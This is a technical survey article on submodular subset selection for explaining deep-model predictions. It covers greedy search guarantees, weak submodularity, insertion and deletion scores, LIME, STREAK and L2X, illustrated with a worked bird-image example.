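# Submodular subset selection for explaining the decisions of deep models

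## Explaining a prediction with a subset of its input, and what submodularity guarantees

Submodular subset selection is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. Given an image classifier and a photograph that it labels "bird", such a method searches for a few parts of the photograph that are enough, on their own, to make the classifier output "bird" again. This is a combinatorial optimisation problem in which every subset of parts has a score and the task is to find a small subset with a high one. The number of subsets doubles with each added part, so trying them all is infeasible for a realistic image. If the score is submodular, meaning that it has a form of diminishing returns, a simple step-by-step search provably comes close to the best subset. Researchers have used this result since 2016 to explain text and image classifiers. The guarantee requires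 the score to have certain properties, and much of the later argument is about whether the scores people use have them.

### From a classifier to a set function

The method starts with a trained classifier and one input, which it divides into n parts. The parts may be pixels, words or columns of a table. For images they are usually patches, segments or superpixels (small clusters of similar neighbouring pixels), each kept or hidden as a unit. Most classifiers accept only complete inputs, so the method needs a way to mask the hidden parts. For any subset S, it masks everything outside S, runs the classifier and records a number, the response G(S). *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) defines G(S) as the probability of the class that the model ranks first on the full input. Because the probability of one class can leave out much of the model's output when the model is unsure,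 the paper also tests a log-likelihood that compares the output on all classes with and without the mask.

The function G depends on the choice of mask. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework and finds many ways of removing a feature among them. Some methods set pixels to zero or grey, some blur them, some replace them with the output of a generative model, and some average the prediction over many replacement values. All of these have side effects. Blurring leaves large smooth things such as mountains recognisable, so information from a "removed" region still reaches the classifier. A constant background adds evidence that was never in the photograph. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which estimates pixel importance from random masks, gives the example of an oval patch on a constant background, which a classifier may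 label a balloon. Two papers that use different masks are therefore maximising different functions, even if they explain the same classifier.

The rest of this discussion uses a small invented example, a photograph of a bird with three regions: the beak b, the wing w and the background g. The response for "bird" is 0 when the mask covers all three regions, and otherwise has the following values:

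| Visible regions | b | w | g | b, w | b, g | w, g | b, w, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

An explanation has to compress this table, which has 2^n entries for n parts. Covert and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. Attribution gives every part a score or rank, while selection returns only a set of influential parts, which amounts to an attribution with only two values.

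A region's attribution score depends on which other regions are visible when it is measured. Hiding one region at a time from the full photograph lowers the response by 0.27 for the beak, 0.17 for the wing and 0.02 for the background. Showing one region at a time gives responses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The Shapley value, a popular compromise from game theory, averages what a region adds over all orders in which the regions could appear. Here the values are about 0.38, 0.28 and 0.06, which sum to the full response of 0.72. All three methods rank the regions in the same order, and a selection method limited to two regions would return the beak and the wing.

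The agreement is partly luck. Suppose the photograph also contains a reflection of the beak that supplies the same evidence, so the two together still give only 0.5. These are the two strongest regions when scored one at a time, but the beak and the wing make a better pair, at 0.7. Axiotis and colleagues prove a version of this for integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. Identical features receive identical scores, so copies of the strongest feature can fill the top of the list and push out everything else. This is reasonable for someone who wants a score for every feature, but a defect for someone who wants a short sufficient list.

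Papers pose the selection problem in several forms. Some maximise G(S) over subsets with at most k parts, some look for the smallest subset that reaches a threshold, and some subtract a penalty for each part and let the size vary. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a study of how hard explanations are to compute, includes a weaker version of the threshold problem. It considers subset-minimal explanations, which reach the threshold but no longer do so if they lose any of their parts. Such an explanation may not be the smallest. In the bird example with a threshold of 0.45, wing plus background is subset-minimal, although the beak alone reaches the threshold. The classical guarantee applies to the form with a size limit.

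Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box method only feeds inputs to the model and reads the outputs. A white-box method uses the model's gradients or internal activations. These give some information about all parts of the input in one pass, but they describe the effect of small changes, and masking a region is a large change. Evaluating G(S) takes only a forward pass, so subset search works on black-box models, and its running time depends essentially on the number of passes.

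### Diminishing returns

A set function is a rule that gives a number to every subset of a fixed collection. The response G is a set function on the parts of one input. The marginal gain of a part x, given that the parts in S are already visible, is

G(x | S) = G(S ∪ {x}) − G(S).

The properties that matter for the guarantee are all statements about marginal gains. In the form that Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, give them:

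- G is monotone if adding a part never lowers it, so that no marginal gain is negative.
- G is normalized if G(∅) = 0.
- G is submodular if G(x | S) ≥ G(x | T) whenever T contains S and x lies outside T. A part's gain never rises as the subset it joins grows.
- G is supermodular if the opposite inequality always holds, so that a part's gain never falls.
- G is modular if it is both. Each part then adds the same amount in every context, and G is a constant plus a sum of fixed weights, one per part.

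An equivalent definition of submodularity, less intuitive but common in proofs, is that G(S) + G(T) ≥ G(S ∪ T) + G(S ∩ T) for every two subsets S and T. Monotonicity is a separate property. For example, a modular function with one negative weight is submodular but not monotone. Some papers still include monotonicity in their definition of submodularity. *Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which brought the approach to image regions, is one of them. Readers may therefore need to check whether a paper uses "submodular" to mean both properties.

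Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the difference with a breakfast example. Coffee and tea are substitutes. Someone who has had one wants the other less, so the two together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. Milk and coffee are complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and one such pair is enough to make a valuation non-submodular. A person's valuation of all subsets of coffee, tea, milk and lemon includes both kinds of relation, so it is neither submodular nor supermodular.

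Bilmes also lists an easier-to-check form of the definition, in which T has just one more part than S. The marginal gains for the bird are as follows.

| Region added | Nothing visible | One other region visible | Both others visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.50 | 0.30 (w) or 0.45 (g) | 0.27 |
| w | 0.40 | 0.20 (b) or 0.35 (g) | 0.17 |
| g | 0.10 | 0.05 (b) or 0.05 (w) | 0.02 |

Every gain is positive, so G is monotone, and the gains fall along each row whichever region comes first, so G is submodular. Checking submodularity this way takes six comparisons with three regions, but more than 10^17 with 49 regions, a seven-by-seven grid. Nobody can do that for a real image, so any claim that G is submodular needs an argument from its formula. A single pair of gains in the wrong order is enough to refute the claim.

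If two regions carry overlapping evidence, as the beak and the wing do here, the second one added has diminishing returns because it adds less than it would have alone. If the classifier responds to two regions only in combination, G is not submodular. For example, if an eye and a beak give 0 separately and 0.6 together, the beak's gain rises from 0 to 0.6 once the eye is visible.

Neural networks plausibly do both. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which uses greedy region search during training, says that complex interactions among regions may prevent an attribution objective from being exactly submodular on every subset.

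### Greedy search and the 1 − 1/e guarantee

Greedy search starts with an empty subset. At each step, it computes the marginal gain of every remaining part and adds the part with the largest gain, stopping when the subset has k parts. In the bird example, the initial gains are 0.5 for the beak, 0.4 for the wing and 0.1 for the background, so the search adds the beak first. With the beak visible, the wing would add 0.2 and the background 0.05, so it adds the wing next. The background comes last, with a gain of 0.02.

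Greedy search differs from sorting parts by their individual scores because it recomputes the gains after every step. Once the beak is selected, the reflected beak from the earlier variant adds nothing, so greedy search selects the wing next. Axiotis and colleagues describe this as conditioning on the parts already selected, which removes their correlation with the rest.

Greedy search also takes far fewer evaluations of G than exhaustive search. Finding the best 10 of 49 regions exhaustively takes about 8.2 billion evaluations, while choosing 10 greedily takes 49 + 48 + … + 40 = 445. Ordering all n regions greedily takes n(n + 1)/2 evaluations, or 1,225 for 49 regions. This quadratic growth is still a problem when each evaluation is a pass through a large vision-language model, which is why Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to build a faster search in *PhaseWin*.

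In the bird example, greedy search happens to find the best subset of every size, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose three sensors cover the points {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, and the score of a set of sensors is the number of points it covers, which is a monotone submodular function. If only two sensors are allowed, greedy search first picks the third, which covers four points. Either remaining sensor then adds only one point, for a total of five, while the first two sensors together cover all six.

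George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher showed in 1978 how bad this can get. If G is monotone, submodular and zero on the empty set, and if S* is the best subset with at most k parts, then the k parts that greedy search selects satisfy

G(S_k) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · G(S*),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and 1 − 1/e is about 0.632. The proof is short, and Dutta and colleagues give it in full. Write S_t for the greedy subset after t steps. Then

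G(S*) ≤ G(S_t ∪ S*)

 ≤ G(S_t) + the sum of G(x | S_t) over the parts x of S* that S_t lacks

 ≤ G(S_t) + k · [G(S_{t+1}) − G(S_t)].

The first line is monotonicity. For the second, add the missing parts of S* to S_t one after another; by submodularity, each gains no more at its turn than it would have gained if it had joined S_t directly. The third line holds because S* has at most k parts and because greedy search picks the part with the largest gain, so no missing part can beat it. Rearranging gives

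G(S*) − G(S_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − 1/k) · [G(S*) − G(S_t)].

Every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum. The gap starts at G(S*), because G(∅) = 0, and after k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · G(S*), which is less than G(S*)/e. For the bird with k = 2, the gap starts at 0.7. The first step has to close at least 0.35 and closes 0.5, leaving 0.2. The second has to close at least 0.1 and closes the full 0.2.

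For small k the bound is higher than 63 per cent. It is 75 per cent for two parts, 70 for three and 65 for ten. The bound also applies to every prefix of the order. Greedy search never revises a choice, so the first j parts of a long run are the parts it would have selected with a limit of j.

Each condition does some work in the proof, and each can fail in practice.

Monotonicity fails when revealing a region lowers the response, which might happen if the region shows another animal. Greedy search then loses its guarantee, even if G is submodular. Other algorithms still have a weaker guarantee. Under a size limit, the best approximation factor that Dutta and colleagues list for non-monotone submodular functions is 0.401.

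The condition that G is zero on the empty set is mostly a formality. A fully masked image rarely has a class probability of exactly zero, but subtracting that baseline from every G(S) meets the condition without changing any marginal gain. The guarantee then applies to the rise above the baseline. Log-likelihoods are never positive, so they need this subtraction, because a fraction of a negative optimum is not a useful bound.

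Without submodularity or some substitute for it, greedy search is not guaranteed to reach any fixed fraction of the best score. In the earlier example, the eye and the beak score 0.6 together but nothing alone. If we add a background region that always contributes 0.1 and allow two regions, greedy search picks the background first, because nothing else has any gain. It then adds the eye or the beak for no benefit and finishes at 0.1, while the best pair scores 0.6. As the background's contribution shrinks, the ratio of the greedy score to the best score approaches zero. One substitute is weak submodularity, which requires diminishing returns only up to a factor.

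The theorem also requires the size limit to be on the number of regions. If regions have different weights and the limit is on their total weight, the simple algorithm is no longer enough and the theorem does not apply as it stands.

Under the same conditions, an algorithm can improve on the greedy method's worst-case guarantee only by doing more work. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, study methods that try every starting set of q parts and complete each one greedily. They prove that, for a fixed k, no algorithm with the same order of computations has a better worst-case guarantee. With k = 10, starting from each part in turn raises the guarantee from 65 to 69 per cent and multiplies the work by roughly n.

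Information about the particular function can improve the guarantee with less effort. Curvature measures how far a part's gain can shrink as other parts are added. It is 0 for a modular function and 1 if some part adds nothing once all the others are present. In the bird example, the background's gain shrinks the most proportionally, from 0.1 to 0.02, so the curvature c is 0.8. The refined guarantee for greedy search, (1 − e^(−c))/c, is then about 0.69 for any size limit.

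The guarantee bounds how far the greedy subset's response can fall below that of the best subset of the same size, given the same G, mask and division of the input. No approximation theorem can establish whether a high G(S) identifies what drives the classifier on the unmasked photograph.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Most papers on image attribution compare explanations using two scores that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed. Both scores require the parts of the image to be ranked from most to least important. The insertion score starts from a masked image and averages the response as the parts are revealed in that order; higher is better. The deletion score starts from the full image and averages the response as the parts are masked in the same order; lower is better. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to test explanations against the classifier rather than against human expectations. If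 a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, an explanation that highlights the road deserves credit, but comparing it with a hand-drawn box around the car would penalise it.

Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, write both scores as plain averages over the steps. Let P_t be the first t parts of the order and V the set of all n parts. Then

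insertion = (1/n) · [G(P_1) + G(P_2) + … + G(P_n)],

deletion = (1/n) · [G(V \ P_1) + G(V \ P_2) + … + G(V \ P_n)],

where V \ P_t means the parts that remain after the first t are gone. This assumes the same mask for both scores. For the greedy order b, w, g, the insertion steps show b, then b and w, then everything:

insertion = (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.72)/3 = 0.64.

The deletion steps leave w and g, then g, then nothing:

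deletion = (0.45 + 0.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.183.

The reverse order, g, w, b, has an insertion score of 0.42 and a deletion score of 0.40. Of the six possible orders, the greedy one has the best insertion and deletion scores.

Insertion and deletion scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same mask, partition and averaging, and these conventions vary. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image to avoid sharp artificial edges, but they replace deleted pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Yoshikawa and Iwata note that some studies stop after a fraction of the pixels, such as 30 or 50 per cent. Gu and colleagues weight each step by the area of the region it adds. With this weighting, if the beak took up 10 per cent of the photograph, the wing 30 and the background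 60, the insertion score for the same order and classifier would be 0.69 instead of 0.64.

When G meets the conditions of the theorem, every prefix of the greedy order reaches at least 63 per cent of the best response for its size. With equal weights, the insertion score of the greedy order is therefore at least 63 per cent of the highest that any order can achieve. The deletion score has no comparable guarantee, because it depends on the response to the regions that remain, which greedy search on G does not take into account when it selects regions. Many region methods therefore maximise a two-sided score, which also counts the response lost when the selected regions are removed. However, Gu and colleagues have proved that this score is submodular only in degenerate cases where it is modular.

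## 2016–2017: the first guarantees, from coverage and weak submodularity

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which became one of the most widely used explanation methods. LIME explains a single prediction by attribution, and a companion procedure, submodular pick, chooses which of many explained predictions a person should look at. The 1 − 1/e guarantee holds exactly for submodular pick, but not for choosing parts within one input. A year later, researchers tried to cover that case with a weaker property than submodularity.

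### LIME's local surrogate

To explain one prediction, LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts masked and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the responses. The surrogate is usually linear, so it predicts the response by adding up one weight for each visible part. If z is a list of ones and zeros that marks the visible parts, LIME chooses the weights w to minimise

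the sum over all copies of π(z) · [G(z) − w·z]²,

where π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by allowing only K non-zero weights. They select the K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refit the weights by least squares.

For the bird from the previous section, suppose that LIME shows each region with probability 1/2, counts all copies equally and fits a surrogate with a constant term. The surrogate's weights then approach 0.38 for the beak, 0.28 for the wing and 0.055 for the background. Each weight is the region's marginal gain, averaged over every combination of the other regions. A linear surrogate therefore can't capture that the wing adds 0.4 alone but only 0.2 beside the beak.

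The image version of LIME does sample in this way. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes how it keeps or replaces each superpixel on an independent coin flip, and by default fills a replaced superpixel with its mean colour. According to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024), its default surrogate is ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Later variants change the sampling or the surrogate. One variant, covered in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), uses random forests to preserve interactions between features.

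### Choosing which explanations to show

One explanation says little about how a classifier behaves in general, and nobody has time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore give the user a budget of B explanations and ask which B inputs to show. For text, they arrange the explanations in a matrix W with one row per document and one column per word, where W_ij is the absolute weight of word j in the explanation of document i. Each word has an overall importance

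I_j = √(W_1j + W_2j + … + W_nj),

so a word that matters in many documents counts for more. The score of a set V of documents is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = the sum of I_j over all words j with W_ij > 0 for some i in V.

This is a weighted coverage function, like the sensor example but with points of unequal value. The marginal gain of a document is the total importance of the words in its explanation that no selected explanation contains. Selecting more documents never adds to these words, and their importances are non-negative and fixed, so the gain never rises as V grows. This makes c submodular. It is also monotone and zero on the empty set, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best coverage.

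In the paper's toy example, five documents contain five words between them. After the search selects the second document, the third adds nothing because its words are already covered. The fifth contains only new words, so the search selects it next. The second and fifth documents together cover four of the five words.

The proof needs no assumption about the classifier, which affects c only through W, so the guarantee would hold even if every explanation in W were wrong. The score also counts a word as fully covered no matter how small its weight is in the selected document.

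Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the selection helps people. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between two text classifiers that separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One had learned from the original posts, and the other from a cleaned version without many of the words that don't generalise. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 against 88.6 per cent) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages (57.3 against 69.0 per cent). Each worker saw six documents with six words highlighted in each, and 100 people took part in each condition. Workers picked the classifier that generalised better considerably more often when submodular pick had chosen the documents than when they were random. Submodular pick also beat random selection when workers deleted words they thought irrelevant and the researchers retrained the classifier.

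These are good results for a coverage objective, although random choice is a weak baseline. They don't show how much of the benefit came from greedy search rather than from preferring documents with important words. The tests of submodular pick also used only text. Superpixels don't recur across photographs the way words recur across documents, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the definition of I_j for images to future work.

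Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, avoid that problem by selecting the local surrogates themselves. They count an input as covered if at least one selected surrogate predicts the classifier's output for it within a set tolerance. A second objective measures how much the selected surrogates reduce the average prediction error when each input uses its best one. Both objectives and their weighted sum are monotone and submodular. On selected datasets, as few as five surrogates nearly matched or exceeded the accuracy of the full set of 500 on new data. In a comparison on census data, the method matched or beat submodular pick in both accuracy and coverage. However, a single linear model for the whole dataset predicted the classifier's output on new data better than even the full set of local surrogates.

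In all this work, the set function scores sets of whole examples or whole explanations. To explain one photograph, a method must instead choose among its regions, which can interact inside the network in any way the network has learned.

### The submodularity ratio

In regression, a similar problem is to choose the k variables out of n that together best predict a target. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) studies this problem and scores each subset by R², the fraction of the target's variance that the best linear combination of its variables explains. R² is monotone, because a regression can always give a new variable a coefficient of zero, but it isn't submodular in general.

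Suppose that two variables have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, and that the target is proportional to their difference. Each variable alone explains only 5 per cent of the target's variance, because most of its variation is shared with the other variable and cancels out in the difference. Together they explain all of it, so the second variable's gain rises from 0.05 to 0.95 once the first is present.

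Das and Kempe measure how bad such cases are. For a set function F, take a subset L that is already selected and a group S of other elements, and divide the sum of the group's individual gains by its joint gain:

[sum of F(x | L) over x in S] / [F(L ∪ S) − F(L)].

The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all L inside a given set U and all groups S of at most k elements. If F is submodular, the individual gains always add up to at least the joint gain, and γ is 1. F is weakly submodular if γ is positive. In the regression example, the fraction for the two variables is (0.05 + 0.05)/1 = 0.1. For the eye and the beak, which give 0 separately and 0.6 together, it is 0. If each gave 0.1 alone and the two still gave 0.6 together, it would be 1/3.

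The greedy guarantee survives with one change to its proof. The joint gain of the elements still missing from the best subset is now at most the sum of their individual gains divided by γ. Each greedy step therefore closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap instead of 1/k, and after k steps

F(S_k) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · F(S*).

The proof only uses sets L inside the greedy solution, so the relevant γ takes U to be that solution. The guarantee is 63 per cent for γ = 1, 39 per cent for γ = 0.5 and about 10 per cent for γ = 0.1. *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm that learns about the function only by evaluating it on subsets can do better for all monotone functions with a given γ, though additional information can help. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) combines the ratio with a generalised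 curvature α and obtains (1 − e^(−αγ))/α, which becomes the earlier curvature bound when γ = 1.

Computing γ directly requires checking every eligible L and S, which is at least as impractical as checking submodularity. For R², Das and Kempe prove that γ is at least the smallest eigenvalue among all covariance matrices of k + |U| variables. This eigenvalue is near zero when one variable is almost a linear combination of others. In the two-variable example, the eigenvalue and γ are both 0.1. But if the target were proportional to the sum of the two variables, each would explain 95 per cent alone, R² would be submodular and γ would be 1, while the eigenvalue would still be 0.1. In their data, Das and Kempe also find that γ is much larger than the eigenvalues of the nearly singular covariance matrices, which helps to explain why greedy regression often works well on highly correlated variables.

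Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, extend the result beyond linear regression. Let l(β) be the log-likelihood of a model with coefficients β, such as logistic regression, and let F(S) be the largest improvement in l over β = 0 when only the coefficients in S may be non-zero. Suppose that for all sufficiently sparse β and β′,

(m/2)·‖β′ − β‖² ≤ l(β) + ⟨∇l(β), β′ − β⟩ − l(β′) ≤ (M/2)·‖β′ − β‖².

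The middle expression is how far l falls below its tangent. The left inequality is restricted strong convexity of −l, and the right one is smoothness. Together they mean that the downward curvature of l is between m and M in every direction that changes few coefficients.

These conditions bound both parts of the submodularity ratio. Let g be the gradient of l with respect to the coefficients in S, taken at the best coefficients for L. The individual gains add up to at least ‖g‖²/(2M) because of the upper limit on the bending, and the joint gain is at most ‖g‖²/(2m) because of the lower limit. Dividing gives γ ≥ m/M, so greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−m/M) of the optimum. The argument establishes full submodularity only when m = M, since m/M is otherwise below 1.

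This result depends on refitting the coefficients in F(S) for each subset S. Using the best coefficients for each subset makes F monotone, and the shape of l around those coefficients controls the interactions. When image regions are masked, the network's weights stay fixed and nothing is refitted, so the theorem gives no bound on γ for the response G(S).

### STREAK

In *Streaming Weak Submodularity*, Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues (2017) apply these ideas to explaining a network's label for an image. They divide the image into superpixels and let f(S) be the likelihood of the label when the network receives only the superpixels in S. They seek the subset of at most k superpixels that maximises f(S). Here f(S) is the response G(S), and the search uses it without a surrogate.

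Their algorithm, STREAK, reads the elements in a single pass. It builds on a simple rule that starts with an empty subset and adds each arriving element if the subset has fewer than k elements and the element's marginal gain is at least τ/k, where τ is a threshold parameter. If the subset reaches k elements, its score is at least τ. If τ is too high, almost no elements qualify, and if it is too low, the subset fills up with the first elements to arrive.

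The bird shows both problems. Let k = 2 and let the regions arrive in the order background, wing, beak.

| τ | Gain needed | Subset selected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | beak | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | wing, beak | 0.70 |
| 0.125 | 0.0625 | background, wing | 0.45 |

A good τ depends on γ and on the best achievable score, neither of which is known in advance. STREAK therefore runs many copies of the rule in parallel, with values of τ spaced by a factor of 1 − ε. These values range from (1 − ε)m/(9k²) to mk, where m is the highest score of any single element so far. When a new element raises m, STREAK drops copies whose τ is now too low and starts copies with higher values. Starting a copy late does not change its result, because every earlier element scored less than τ/k alone and the rule would have rejected it. At the end, STREAK returns the best subset from any copy, or the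 best single element if that scores higher.

The number of elements in memory is proportional to (k log k)/ε and doesn't grow with the length of the stream. The number of evaluations per element is proportional to (log k)/ε.

If f is non-negative, monotone and weakly submodular, and if the elements arrive in random order, the expected score of STREAK's output is at least

(1 − ε) · γ · (3 − e^(−γ/2) − 2√(2 − e^(−γ/2)))/2

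times the optimum. This was the first constant-factor guarantee for streaming with such functions, but the constant is tiny. Even for γ = 1 and negligible ε it is about 0.016, or 1.6 per cent. A much simpler bound is stronger for short explanations. The best single element always scores at least γ/k of the optimum, which for k = 5 and γ = 1 is 20 per cent. The new theorem improves on this only when k is larger than about 60.

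Elenberg and colleagues describe their bound as loose. On submodular functions, STREAK performs the same computation as an earlier streaming algorithm that has a much better known guarantee. *Cardinality constrained submodular maximization for random streams* (2021) gives 1/2 as the best possible factor for submodular streaming when elements arrive in the worst order and memory is limited.

Weakly submodular functions have no constant factor at all in the worst order. The counterexample contains h elements of type u, h elements of type v and a large number of dummies that never affect the score. With u(S) and v(S) for the numbers of each type in S, the score is

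f(S) = min{2u(S) + 1, 2v(S)}.

This function is monotone and has a submodularity ratio of at least 0.5. With a limit of 2h elements, the best subset contains every u and every v and scores 2h. But suppose all the v elements arrive last. Until the first one arrives, every subset scores zero, so no algorithm can distinguish a u element from a dummy. If an algorithm's memory holds only a small fraction of the stream, a suitable order makes it discard nearly all the u elements. Without any u elements, the score cannot exceed 1, however many v elements the algorithm keeps.

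*Streaming Methods for Restricted Strongly Convex Functions with Applications to Prototype Selection* (Gurumoorthy and Dhurandhar, 2018) identifies a condition that rules this out. Suppose the fraction in the definition of γ, computed for groups of k elements added to the empty set, lies between positive constants r and R. Then keeping the k elements with the highest individual scores gives at least r/R of the optimum, whatever order the elements arrive in. In the counterexample, all h of the v elements together score 1 and each scores 1 alone, so the fraction is h, which has no fixed upper limit. Regression objectives that satisfy the convexity and smoothness conditions do have such a limit. However, the rule ranks elements separately. If an image contains many copies of the same evidence, R is large and the guarantee is weak.

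The random-order assumption and the negative result matter little for a single photograph. A program can shuffle 30 superpixels before it starts, keep them all in memory and go through them any number of times, while the negative result applies only to algorithms that process each element once.

### The test on flower photographs

For the image experiment, Elenberg and colleagues used Inception V3, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and retrained it to distinguish five types of flower. They divided each photograph into at most 30 superpixels and selected five. They compared their method with three versions of LIME, which choose the five superpixels by the largest weights, by greedy forward selection on the surrogate, or by Lasso.

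STREAK ran about ten times faster than LIME, averaged over 40 runs on eight example explanations. The paper attributes the difference mainly to LIME having to classify many randomly masked images before it can fit anything. This is an advantage of searching the network's response directly, and streaming may have contributed little. Ordinary greedy search needs only 140 evaluations to choose five of 30 superpixels. STREAK may need more, because the bound in the paper's proof allows up to seven copies to run at once for ε = 0.75 and up to 68 for ε = 0.1, although copies with the same subset can share evaluations. The running-time comparison doesn't include ordinary greedy search on f.

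The evidence on the quality of the explanations is weaker. From a visual comparison of a few photographs, the paper reports that STREAK finds the flower while some versions of LIME miss it. In another example, the goal is to find the regions that support "rose", the network's second choice for a picture of a sunflower, and the paper reports that STREAK finds the most rose-like parts. It compares the explanations only with human expectations and gives them no numerical score.

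The theorem doesn't cover this experiment. Elenberg and colleagues say that f is in general neither monotone nor submodular when it is the network's likelihood, and they give no lower bound on its submodularity ratio. If the network responds to two regions only in combination, the ratio can be zero. The evidence that greedy selection finds good explanations is therefore empirical and comes from a few images.

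The theory does fit another experiment in the paper, which selects up to 80 of 4,692 features for a logistic regression that detects phishing websites. The convexity conditions give weak submodularity here under mild assumptions about the data. For most settings, the features STREAK selected gave a likelihood comparable to those selected by a slower local search, which tries to swap each new feature for one already selected. STREAK took 5 to 70 per cent as long to select up to 80 features as local search took to select up to 40, depending on ε.

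The theory can also apply to images if the score is the fit of LIME's surrogate. In an appendix, Elenberg and colleagues use STREAK to choose which superpixels the surrogate may use. This score is monotone because allowing another superpixel never worsens the fit, and the results for regression can bound its submodularity ratio. The explanations looked similar to those from LIME's own selection methods, and in some cases better. STREAK lost its speed advantage here because LIME still had to classify all the masked images.

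A high submodularity ratio is easy to get for the surrogate. When LIME uses an independent coin flip to decide whether to show each region, the variables in the regression are uncorrelated apart from sampling noise. If all copies have equal weight, R² is then close to a sum of one contribution per region, and the ratio is close to 1. This follows from how LIME samples, so it holds for any network, even one with many interactions between regions.

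Optimising the surrogate's fit can therefore give a different answer from optimising the response. In the earlier example, greedy search on the response ended with a score of 0.1 and missed the eye and beak, which together score 0.6. The surrogate gives the eye and the beak weights of 0.3 each and the background a weight of 0.1, so greedy search on its fit selects the eye and beak.

The surrogate can also mislead, because it describes images with about half their regions visible. With 30 superpixels and fair coin flips, only about one sampled image in 6,000 shows five or fewer superpixels. A network that needs at least ten visible regions to recognise anything would not respond to any five on their own, yet a linear model could still fit the half-masked images well.

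## 2018–2021: networks trained to select features for each input

LIME and STREAK start afresh for every input and run the classifier many times to select a few superpixels. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, moved most of this work into a training phase. Their method, L2X, trains a neural network on many inputs to output a subset of features directly, so explaining a new input takes a single forward pass. They call the task instance-wise feature selection because the subset can differ for every input, whereas ordinary feature selection chooses one subset for a whole dataset.

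L2X also uses a different score from STREAK, which maximises the classifier's response to one masked photograph. L2X maximises how much information the selected features give about the classifier's label, averaged over many inputs.

### The L2X objective

Let X be a random input with d features, and let Y be a random label with the probabilities that the classifier outputs for X. Y is the classifier's label and not the true one, so training needs no labelled data. An explainer takes an input x and returns a probability distribution over subsets of exactly k features. If S is a subset from this distribution and X_S contains the features in S, L2X looks for the explainer that maximises the mutual information

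I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X_S) is the average uncertainty that remains once the selected features are known.

Chen and colleagues prove that the best explainer picks, for each x, the subset S with the highest average value of log P(Y | x_S), where the average is over the classifier's own output for the full x. P(Y | x_S) is the probability of the label given only the selected values. A classifier doesn't supply this probability, because computing it means averaging over everything the hidden features might have been. L2X therefore uses an approximation Q and relies on the inequality

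E[log P(Y | X_S)] ≥ E[log Q(Y | X_S)],

in which the two sides are equal only if Q matches P. Since H(Y) doesn't depend on the explainer, raising the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the mutual information. In principle Q needs a separate distribution for every subset, which for four of 49 image patches means 211,876 of them. L2X replaces them all with one network that reads the input with every unselected feature set to zero.

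Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The explainer network reads x and gives every feature a weight.
2. The weights and some random noise produce a soft mask, which is close to one for at most k features and close to zero for the rest. The mask approximates random sampling of features in a form that gradients can pass through.
3. The approximating network reads x multiplied by the mask and predicts the label.
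4. A gradient step adjusts both networks so that the prediction moves closer to the classifier's output.

After training, the explainer simply returns the k features with the largest weights.

### Mutual information as a set function

If the same subset A of features serves every input, f(A) = I(X_A; Y) is an ordinary set function. It is zero on the empty set, and it is monotone because extra features can't increase the average uncertainty. Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that it is also submodular if the features are independent of each other once the label is known. *Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2015) gives a short derivation, which writes the marginal gain of a feature m as

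f(m | A) = H(X_m | X_A) − H(X_m | X_A, Y).

Under conditional independence, the second term is H(X_m | Y), whatever A contains. The first term cannot rise as A grows, so the gain cannot rise either, and greedy search has its full guarantee. For example, if the label is a fair bit and two features each copy it correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the first copy gives 0.53 bits of information about the label and the second adds 0.21.

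Greedy selection by mutual information has no approximation guarantee in general. In Krause and Guestrin's counterexample, the label is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, which is 1 exactly when they differ. Either bit alone gives no information about the label, but both together give 1 bit. The submodularity ratio is 0, as in the example of the eye and the beak, so weak submodularity gives no guarantee either.

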